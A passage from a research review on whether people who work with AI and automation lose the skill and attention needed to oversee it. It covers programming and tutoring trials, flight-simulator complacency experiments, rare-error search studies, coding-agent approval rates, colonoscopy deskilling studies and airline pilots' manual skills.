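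The most encouraging evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of call centre workers who had an AI assistant that suggested replies. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites their finding that when the assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The workers seem to have learned something from the suggestions. This is plausible because they still ran the conversations themselves and saw how customers reacted to each reply, while a student who pastes in an AI's code may get no feedback except that it works. However, the faster chats don't show that the workers could notice when a suggested reply was wrong.

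### Answers, hints and explanations

Liu and colleagues could not tell whether hints are safer than answers, because people chose which to ask for. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and a third group practised without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises the results.

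The students with the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken alone. The students with the hint-giving tutor did 127 percent better in practice and about the same as the group without AI on the exam. So the tutor seems to have prevented the harm, though Fan points out that the trial suggests this but doesn't establish it. The tutor also had no detectable benefit on the exam, despite the gains in practice. A teacher who sees good work done with an AI's help can tell very little about what the student has learned, and the same must be true of an employer who looks at a programmer's output.

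Limiting AI help does not always change what people learn. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a programming course in which some students had unrestricted AI and others had an AI coach with a limited number of hints. It reports that both groups improved by similar amounts on a test of concepts between the second and seventh weeks, and did equally well on their assignments. The students with the coach became more confident in their own competence, which is worrying if their knowledge did not improve more than the other group's. The comparison was imperfect because a few students who got stuck looked at the screens of classmates with unrestricted AI.

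Access to an AI can also help people do better later without it. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those with an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone. In a trial by Barcaui, however, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot did worse than people who had studied in the usual way, scoring 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

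These results are easier to reconcile if what matters is who does the thinking. An AI that explains an idea can leave the person to apply it, while an AI that supplies the answer usually doesn't. In another trial that Fan cites, Kumar and colleagues reversed the usual roles by having people practise empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. The participants improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. But researchers can only assign people to a type of AI, not to a way of thinking. A person can still read a hint without thinking about it, or examine a finished answer closely.

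### Years of practice

Nearly all of these experiments lasted between an hour and a few weeks, but skill in programming takes years to develop. Yao studied a longer period, using records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and compete in contests. The records did not show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it: users solved more problems on the first attempt, needed fewer attempts for each problem and less often made quick corrections to a failed solution.

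After the release of ChatGPT, users whose practice showed these signs more strongly tended to improve less. Users one standard deviation higher on these signs tended to gain about 18 fewer contest rating points, roughly 6 percent of the average gain over the period. This is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's explanation, because people who rarely have to correct a failed solution get less practice at finding errors. The association was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had qualified for one of two elite competitions that ban AI. Among users who started on Codeforces after AI tools arrived and reached the university competition, a stronger shift towards the signs of AI use was associated with better team results, though this association narrowly missed statistical significance.

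Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that mainly the second group enters contests without AI. This would fit the experiments well, but the evidence is indirect. Users who improve or choose easier problems will also solve more on the first attempt. Codeforces does not supervise its contests, so some users may have used AI to raise their ratings, which would make any loss of skill look smaller than it was.

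Lawyers show similar variation. Yao cites a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which some patent lawyers used AI for drafting and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them did either very well or badly. Some juniors may therefore have learned faster with AI, while others hardly learned at all.

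Most of the AI systems in these studies are now outdated. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, Bergh and Vassar used ChatGPT-4.5, and Sankaranarayanan used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer systems could make the loss larger, because they leave people fewer errors to fix. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with an agent than with their chat assistant, since an agent requires less from the user. Newer systems may also explain code better, which would help people who ask. But the mistakes they still make are likely to be subtler, so an overseer may need to know more to catch them.

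### Is checking the same skill as doing?

Most of this evidence measures what people know, while the claim is about whether they check. Shen and Tamkin chose their questions with oversight in mind, but people taking a debugging quiz are shown which code to examine and asked about errors. An overseer gets code that looks finished and has to decide whether to look for errors. Even a perfect quiz would therefore measure only the chance that someone who looks for an error will spot it, not the chance that they will look or that they will act on what they find.

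People who can do a task are probably better at checking it. Dissanayake and colleagues' agent wrote code that ignored refunds. To notice this in the code, a person had to know that refunds should reduce the total, and they would need to know that to write the program correctly too. The more advanced programmers in that experiment fixed more of the errors.

But a person can have either skill without the other. Someone can write a working program by changing it until it passes its tests, without learning to imagine how it could pass them and still fail. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that students who can write code can't necessarily debug it. People can also check work they couldn't have done themselves. For example, a person who knows nothing about Trio can run Shen and Tamkin's timer and see that it skips a second.

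Passive use probably harms checking more for some errors than for others. If an error shows up in what the program does, the overseer mainly needs to know what the program is for and which cases to try. An AI user may know this as well as anyone, since they had to tell the AI what they wanted. If an error, such as a security flaw, stays hidden until something unusual happens, the overseer often has to find it in the code itself. The agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study did not know what parts of their own programs were for, which should matter most for these hidden errors.

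Studies that count errors come closer to measuring oversight. Pădurean and colleagues analysed the work of 917 students in an introductory programming course who asked GPT-4o-mini to write code. Whenever the code was correct, the researchers' software secretly added a small bug. The students had to fix the code, either by editing it or by sending a new request, which usually produced another version with another bug. They were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, when the software had planted a bug than when the AI had misunderstood their request.

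This was good practice in repairing code, and many students said it had made them more careful. But the course staff had warned them that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and failed tests showed them when it had, so they rarely had to discover for themselves that something was wrong. Every student also worked in the same way, so the study can't show whether people who write their own code become better at finding bugs than people who review an AI's.

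In *EduPanel* (2026), people had to find the errors without failed tests to guide them. Experts stated how far they agreed with each of an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught about half of the errors in which the AI reported something that was not there, but only 40 percent of those in which it missed something. The experts accepted more than half of the errors, or at least didn't clearly object to them, even though they had rated the videos themselves.

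False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 ratings and 50 of them are wrong. At these rates, experts would catch 22 of the errors and object to 95 of the 950 correct ratings, so fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified. Training that makes people more suspicious would help them catch more errors, but it could easily add even more false alarms. Counting the errors someone catches is therefore not enough to tell whether they have become a better overseer.

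A direct test of the claim would have some people write programs and others review an AI's programs for the same length of time. Both groups would then check AI-written code that none of them had seen before, some of it correct and some with seeded errors. The code should be new because writing a program might make people better at checking only that program, which would be little help to a programmer who can write only a small part of the code they approve.

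## Attention when a machine does the routine checking

A programmer can know what a program should do and still miss an error in it because they weren't paying attention. Attention can start to lapse within half an hour, even without any loss of skill or confidence. Psychologists studying aviation measured such lapses long before AI agents existed. They gave people a machine that corrected most faults and counted how many of the remaining faults the people caught.

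### Watching gauges in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three jobs at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges that a program also monitored. In each ten-minute block, a pointer shifted from its normal position 16 times. Usually the program detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected it. When the program missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key.

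For some people, the program caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 out of 16. For the others, the number alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Everyone knew that the program was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In each of the 11 later blocks, the people whose program varied in reliability caught more of the faults it missed, and they were catching over 80 percent after the fourth block. People whose program had constant reliability did far worse, although both groups had been good at spotting faults when working entirely by hand. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with the same simulation and 40 people in total. With constant reliability, people caught only about a third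 of the missed faults, and the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they caught faults very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

Complacency therefore seems to arise only when other tasks compete for attention. A programmer who reads one change without interruption is more like the people who had only gauges to watch, while one who supervises several agents and answers messages at the same time is more like the people with three jobs.

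People whose program missed 7 faults in every 16 were no better at catching faults than people whose program missed 2, despite having more practice. This fits only loosely with the usual explanation of automation complacency, that it arises because a system usually works. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed another explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people who keep meeting something under the same conditions make up their minds about it early and stop reconsidering. On this view, people stopped watching because the program's performance was predictable, even when it was poor.

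The people who caught more faults did not do worse at steering or managing fuel, so the others probably had attention to spare. However, the researchers had told everyone to focus on those two tasks, so some may have missed faults because they were following instructions. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray later objected that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because someone who checks a gauge as often as its failure rate justifies will still be looking elsewhere during some failures.

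Poor monitoring is also harder to notice when the machine is good. If a program catches 87.5 percent of faults and a person catches a third of the rest, together they catch about 92 percent. If the person caught four fifths of the rest, the total would rise only to 97.5 percent. A manager who sees 92 percent might be satisfied, and would not learn how little the person was contributing until the program stopped working.

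Real systems fail much less often than this one did. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment in which the automation failed once in a 30-minute session. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias. It also found that experts, too, are prone to complacency and that simple practice does not overcome it. Ten years of programming may therefore help a reviewer understand an error without making them any more likely to be looking when it appears.

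### Taking over after a failure

People can also look at the right things without taking them in. As a result, someone who has been watching a machine struggles to take over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, made some or all of the decisions. When the system failed, people who had left everything to it took longer to decide what to do than people who had worked by hand. They had noticed the individual facts about as well, but understood less well what those facts meant. People who had kept part of the decision for themselves were less affected.

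Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working something out to passively receiving it. This resembles the generation effect, but people lost track of the current situation rather than failing to learn a lasting skill. They could presumably have caught up by spending a few minutes on the details. A pilot may not have that time, but a programmer usually does, unless the faulty code is already running and customers can't log in.

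It also matters which part of the job the machine takes. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people manage a changing situation on a computer. While the machine worked, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. When the machine chose between options instead, people had less work and understood the situation better, but their performance improved only slightly.

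These results cast doubt on whether people can stay in control of an AI agent by deciding what it should do and leaving the coding to it. People who do this no longer carry out the work themselves, which is what harmed recovery in the experiment, although its task required quick reactions.

### Why people miss rare errors

The rarity of errors is a problem even for a reviewer who has no other tasks. Researchers study this by asking people to search a display for a target and say whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiments of this kind by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same problem in trained radiologists and airport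 security staff.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these by measuring sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before they say "target". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that research has consistently found that rarity mainly changes the criterion. People recognise targets about as well as before but become more reluctant to report them, so they usually raise fewer false alarms as well. They may also give up each search sooner.

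Feedback can make people even more reluctant to report a target, because hearing after every search that they were right to find nothing teaches them that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment on spotting road hazards in which people missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. In another experiment, researchers exaggerated how often people had missed a cancer in breast X-rays, and people became too willing to report one. When a programmer approves code and nothing goes wrong, they are in effect told that they were right to find nothing. This feedback is also misleading, since some of the errors they missed will not have caused trouble yet.

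Without feedback, people sometimes do the opposite and stretch a category to include borderline cases when examples of it become rare. Researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change. A code reviewer who rarely sees a serious bug, for example, might start to object to harmless matters of style. Researchers have found the effect mostly when people classify items one at a time, and not reliably when they search for something.

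Another explanation is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some people and 50 percent for the others. After a quarter of the searches, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses. Leaving the targets' rarity out of a statistical model made little difference to how well it predicted misses, but leaving out mind wandering made its predictions much worse.

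This can't be the full explanation, because people whose minds wandered took longer to decide that no target was present, whereas people who rarely saw targets decided faster. An effect of mind wandering was also much easier to detect than an effect of rarity, because Dewis and colleagues could compare each person's focused searches with their distracted ones, while rarity differed only between two groups of about 30 people. Still, a reviewer whose mind has wandered needs a break or a shorter list, while one who has become reluctant to object needs to believe that there are errors to find.

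Remedies for missing rare targets have been hard to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. In that method, people did short bursts of searches with many targets, and were told whether they were right, between long stretches with few targets and no feedback. This also led them to raise more false alarms.

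### A thousand outputs

Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30 percent of targets when targets appeared 1 percent of the time. Suppose a reviewer with the same miss rate checks 1,000 AI outputs, 10 of which contain an error. They catch 7 errors and miss 3. Now suppose the AI improves and makes only one error in 1,000 outputs. The reviewer is probably more likely to miss that error than any one of the 10, but at most one error can get through. The work is therefore safer even if the reviewer is less reliable, unless the remaining error is much more serious than the earlier ones.

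A reviewer can miss a larger share of rare errors without being bored or careless. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, they should object to an output when

P(evidence | error) ÷ P(evidence | no error) > [P(no error) ÷ P(error)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The left side measures how strongly the evidence points to an error. Suppose that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. With 10 errors in 1,000, the right side is 99 ÷ 100, or about 1. With one error in 1,000, it is 999 ÷ 100, or about 10, so the reviewer should require evidence ten times as strong.

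The table also depends on an assumption about the reviewer's skill. The reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks. These impressions follow one bell curve for sound outputs and another for faulty ones, with averages three standard deviations apart. All of these numbers are invented.

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Share of errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
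| 10 | 9.3 | 7% | 67 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 23% | 12 |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in both rows, but misses more than three times the share of errors in the second. Keeping the old standard when errors become rarer isn't worth it at the assumed costs, because for every 6,000 outputs the reviewer would catch only one more error and raise more than 300 more false alarms.

An employer may reasonably disagree with a reviewer about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The reviewer has to deal with every false alarm, often in an argument with a colleague, and may never hear about a miss. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the reviewer treats it as only 10 times as bad, they will object too rarely, however hard they concentrate.

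The rarity of errors also changes what the job is like. At two minutes per output, the reviewer in the first row finds an error about every three and a half hours. The reviewer in the second row finds one about every 43 hours, and could easily work a full week without finding any. Their checking still makes a difference, but they rarely see evidence of it.

### Approving what an agent does

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. People who get a long series of harmless requests may start to approve them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests.

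The 93 percent approval rate doesn't measure how carefully users read the requests. If 93 percent of the requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share. To measure attention, researchers would need to add some requests that a careful person should refuse and see how many users refuse them. Recording how long users spend on each request would also help, although an attentive user can recognise a familiar command in a second.

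Anthropic also published figures in 2026 on how people use Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching for signs of trouble. That could be a better use of their attention, provided they keep watching. The figures don't show how many mistakes either group missed, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it before they became experienced.

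Experiments with planted errors measure detection directly, but most make errors far too common. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study met a hidden error in a third of their tasks, and those in Marcoccia and colleagues' study got wrong advice on every question. Such experiments are useful for comparing people or methods of checking, but they probably overstate how many errors the same people would catch in ordinary work, where they might approve hundreds of sound changes in a row.

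The prevalence research suggests another reason why Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed more hidden errors after seeing their first results. They chose better checks, but they had also just learned that code could pass the compulsory checks and still be wrong. Being told that errors were common may have made them more willing to believe they had found one.

### Minutes or months

These effects appear within 20 minutes, so skill loss is an unlikely explanation. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people alternate between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated, four times over. They found no significant decline when people returned to manual control, though each task was automated for a group of only six.

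Learned helplessness is harder to rule out on speed alone, because Seligman and Maier's dogs received their 64 shocks in little more than an hour and a half, and Hiroto's students needed far less time. But the people watching gauges always had control, since the pointer returned to the centre whenever they noticed a fault and pressed the right key. When the researchers turned the program off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had worked with constant reliability also began to catch more faults, although they did not reach the level of the other group. The habit of not looking may therefore persist after the program is turned off, at least for a while.

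An employer could separate some of these causes by planting a few errors throughout the working day and recording when people catch them. If programmers do well in the first ten minutes of each morning and badly an hour later, their attention is the likely problem, because a night's sleep restores attention but not a lost skill. If their score in those first ten minutes falls from month to month, they may be losing skill, giving up or coming to expect fewer errors. Planting many more errors for a day and telling people the results should quickly help those who had stopped expecting errors, but would do much less for those who could no longer recognise them.

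## Loss of skill among experienced professionals

Few employers have records that would show a programmer's skills declining from month to month, but colonoscopy clinics have such records for their doctors. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the inside of the body with a camera) looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. It is a common measure of doctors' performance because those with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

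### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used this rate to test whether working with AI makes doctors worse at working without it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed a system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system switched itself on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the system was installed. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

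The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before they started using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for this fall of 6.0 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be slight or more than a third of the original rate. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

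The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as before (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). But these are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

The fall also varied between centres and between doctors. At the two centres with the highest initial rates, detection fell by 12.1 and 8.4 points, while at the other two it fell by about 4 points and 1 point. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the women would have made about two thirds of the extra detections. A typical doctor in the study may therefore have lost much less than 6 points.

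### Objections and replies

Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison centre without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed to the workload. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths.

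Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of this increase to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may not have been much busier overall, since they had lost their screening work. But patients from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that the suspension could have affected the result.

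The later patients were more often men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The statistical model adjusted for age only by whether patients were under 60, with no distinction between a 61-year-old and an 85-year-old, so age differences could still have affected the results.

Detection was also lower than before on days when doctors had AI, at 25.3 percent. In randomised trials, AI raises the rate by about 8 points on average, so equally skilled doctors with similar patients should have reached the mid-30s. The doctors may have become worse, with AI making up about half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that, if it is right, the randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors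 who work without it in those trials also use it on other days.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could truly lose a skill in three months. They still practised it, doing 648 of these colonoscopies without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier period. A change of habit seems more likely than a lack of practice. Someone who is used to a machine marking growths may search less thoroughly when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues similarly assume that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. If this happened in Poland, the doctors got worse at searching for adenomas but could still recognise one when they looked at it.

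In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". On this view, doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. That change might be worthwhile, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how well doctors exposed the bowel wall or how long they inspected it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result, and asked for rigorous trials.

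### Later evidence

A larger study has since found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

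The table compares the two studies. The Norwegian figures count colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

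The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using AI as before (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). But the lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one is still possible. The AI also didn't improve these doctors' performance while they were using it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case they had little chance to become dependent on it.

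Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling may therefore disappear once the AI is gone, which would be easier to explain as a change of habit than as a loss of skill. That is only partly reassuring for programmers, because they will keep using AI agents.

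Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm caused by the AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed research on AI and doctors' reasoning. Its only evidence that unassisted skill declines came from the Polish study. Sánchez classed that evidence as a "signal", a label for findings from single studies or from designs that leave other explanations open.

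Studies in pathology and radiology mostly measure how well people perform with AI, rather than whether they lose skill. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes eight pathologists who examined 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, with and without AI. The AI made them more accurate at identifying invasive cancer overall, but in some cases they relied on it too much and missed cancers they had diagnosed correctly without it. This is automation bias during AI use, and doesn't show that the pathologists became less skilled. Cottingham's *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* mentions a radiology study in which trainees made fewer errors when they examined X-rays with AI. Laurah Turner, who works on AI in medical education, told Cottingham that this study and the Polish one are not really comparable because they differ in specialty, design and participants.

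*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) gives a better example of lost skill. It describes a group of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A decade without practice is a much more plausible cause of forgetting than three months with some practice, although the example covers only one group.

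### What airline pilots forgot

Pilots have worked with automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots could still fly by hand. In one condition, they had neither the autopilot nor the flight director, which shows pilots what control movements to make. As they flew toward the airport, they strayed from their assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. They strayed from their assigned speed on 7 occasions, compared with 4 on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant. Yet only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying without these aids.

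The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally guides the aircraft along a programmed route. All but one could tune the older radio equipment, and all but one could fly to a radio beacon, so nearly all of them still knew how to use it. But seven misjudged when to break off a landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. The pilots seem to have made their worst errors because they didn't consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of all this is "flat-out intellectual work".

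Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. When an altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true altitude, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, which were working. Twelve pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked. A code reviewer could similarly comment that a result looks odd and then approve the code without investigating.

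The experiment doesn't prove that automation eroded these skills, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the pilots and no comparison group. The pilots had also practised the two kinds of skill to different degrees, which could explain part of the difference. Eleven sometimes turned off the autopilot while keeping the flight director on, but none ever practised navigating with the older equipment. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that avoids this problem, because its pilots stopped flying altogether after their training. Four months later, their control of the aircraft had held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

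Pilots who thought more often about things unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots lose the skill because they no longer follow the flight closely when the computer navigates. But the researchers measured unrelated thoughts and errors in the same sessions, so the pilots may simply have been distracted that day.

### Why thinking fades before movement

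In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on how skills decline without practice. People lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice they performed 1.4 standard deviations worse, enough to move an average performer to about the 8th percentile of a group. People lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more when a task required accuracy than when it required speed.

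A likely reason is that practised movements require little recall. A pilot holding an altitude by hand sees the altimeter needle move and corrects the altitude, and the needle's next movement prompts the next correction. After thousands of repetitions, the pilot does this without thinking. Procedures require more recall because finishing one step often gives no hint of the next. The pilot can look up the details of a step but must first remember that the step exists. Forgetting one step can also ruin a procedure, while a pilot can correct a clumsy movement a second later.

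Reviewing an AI's output is almost entirely mental work that depends on accuracy. A programmer who hasn't written code for a year can still type quickly and probably finds code easy to read. They are more likely to lose the habit of asking what happens if two customers buy the last ticket at the same moment. They can look up anything they have forgotten, but only if the question occurs to them.

However, reviewers may lose less skill than the people in Arthur and colleagues' figures, who had stopped practising altogether, often soon after learning the skill. A reviewer still reads code every day and may have ten years of experience. How much practice that reading provides probably depends on how closely they read.

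### People who never learned the skill

A trainee who uses AI from the start may never learn the skill, a risk called never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing this concept together with deskilling and mis-skilling, in which people learn something false from an AI's errors. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* calls the loss of opportunities to learn "upskilling inhibition".

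In 2026, Ke and colleagues applied the idea of never-skilling to medical training. According to Cottingham, Nan Liu of the Duke-NUS Medical School and his team propose that trainees may fail to learn clinical reasoning, and may also fail to learn when to trust an AI and when to verify its answers. A trainee who lacks this second skill could oversee AI poorly despite knowing a lot of medicine.

Experienced people can suffer from never-skilling too, because nobody is an expert in everything. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* gives the example of an experienced clinician who meets a condition they know little about. Shen and Tamkin's programmers similarly worked with an unfamiliar library, and those with an AI assistant learned less about it. An experienced programmer could therefore lose old skills while failing to acquire new ones.

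Measuring people before and after they use AI can reveal deskilling but not never-skilling, because a trainee has no earlier skill to lose. To detect never-skilling, researchers need to compare trainees who learn with AI to trainees who learn without it, which Pedersen and colleagues did not do. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant change in the less experienced doctors once the AI was removed. But the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and the doctors might have improved in that time if they had never used AI.

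Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with and without AI and found that those who had trained with it performed better in later colonoscopies. However, they studied only six doctors and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that hospitals should perhaps restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic competence. The colonoscopy studies give little support for this so far. The results for novice programmers are more worrying, because many could not maintain programs an AI had written for them.

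### Whether confidence falls too

Many doctors and nurses worry about losing skills. For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the research firm Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77 percent of the doctors and 70 percent of the nurses were concerned about deskilling. The survey did not measure whether they had lost skills, and Wolters Kluwer sells a medical reference that clinicians use to check AI answers.

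In the same survey, 73 percent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Since 74 percent of all the clinicians were concerned about deskilling, at least 47 percent were both concerned and confident. Their concern may have been about their colleagues or about the future.

That question comes closer to measuring self-efficacy than anything in the main studies of skill. Budzyń and colleagues, Pedersen and colleagues, and Casner and colleagues report no measure of it. Casner and colleagues asked pilots how much they had practised, but not how well they expected to do. So nobody knows whether these experts' confidence fell along with their performance.

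If skill falls while confidence holds, learned helplessness is the wrong model for experts, because a helpless person expects to fail. The limited evidence suggests that these experts had not given up. The Polish doctors decided what to remove whether or not the AI was on, and they could find more adenomas by searching harder, so their actions affected the results. When the airspeed readings failed in the simulator, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, but 15 of the 16 eventually worked out what was wrong.

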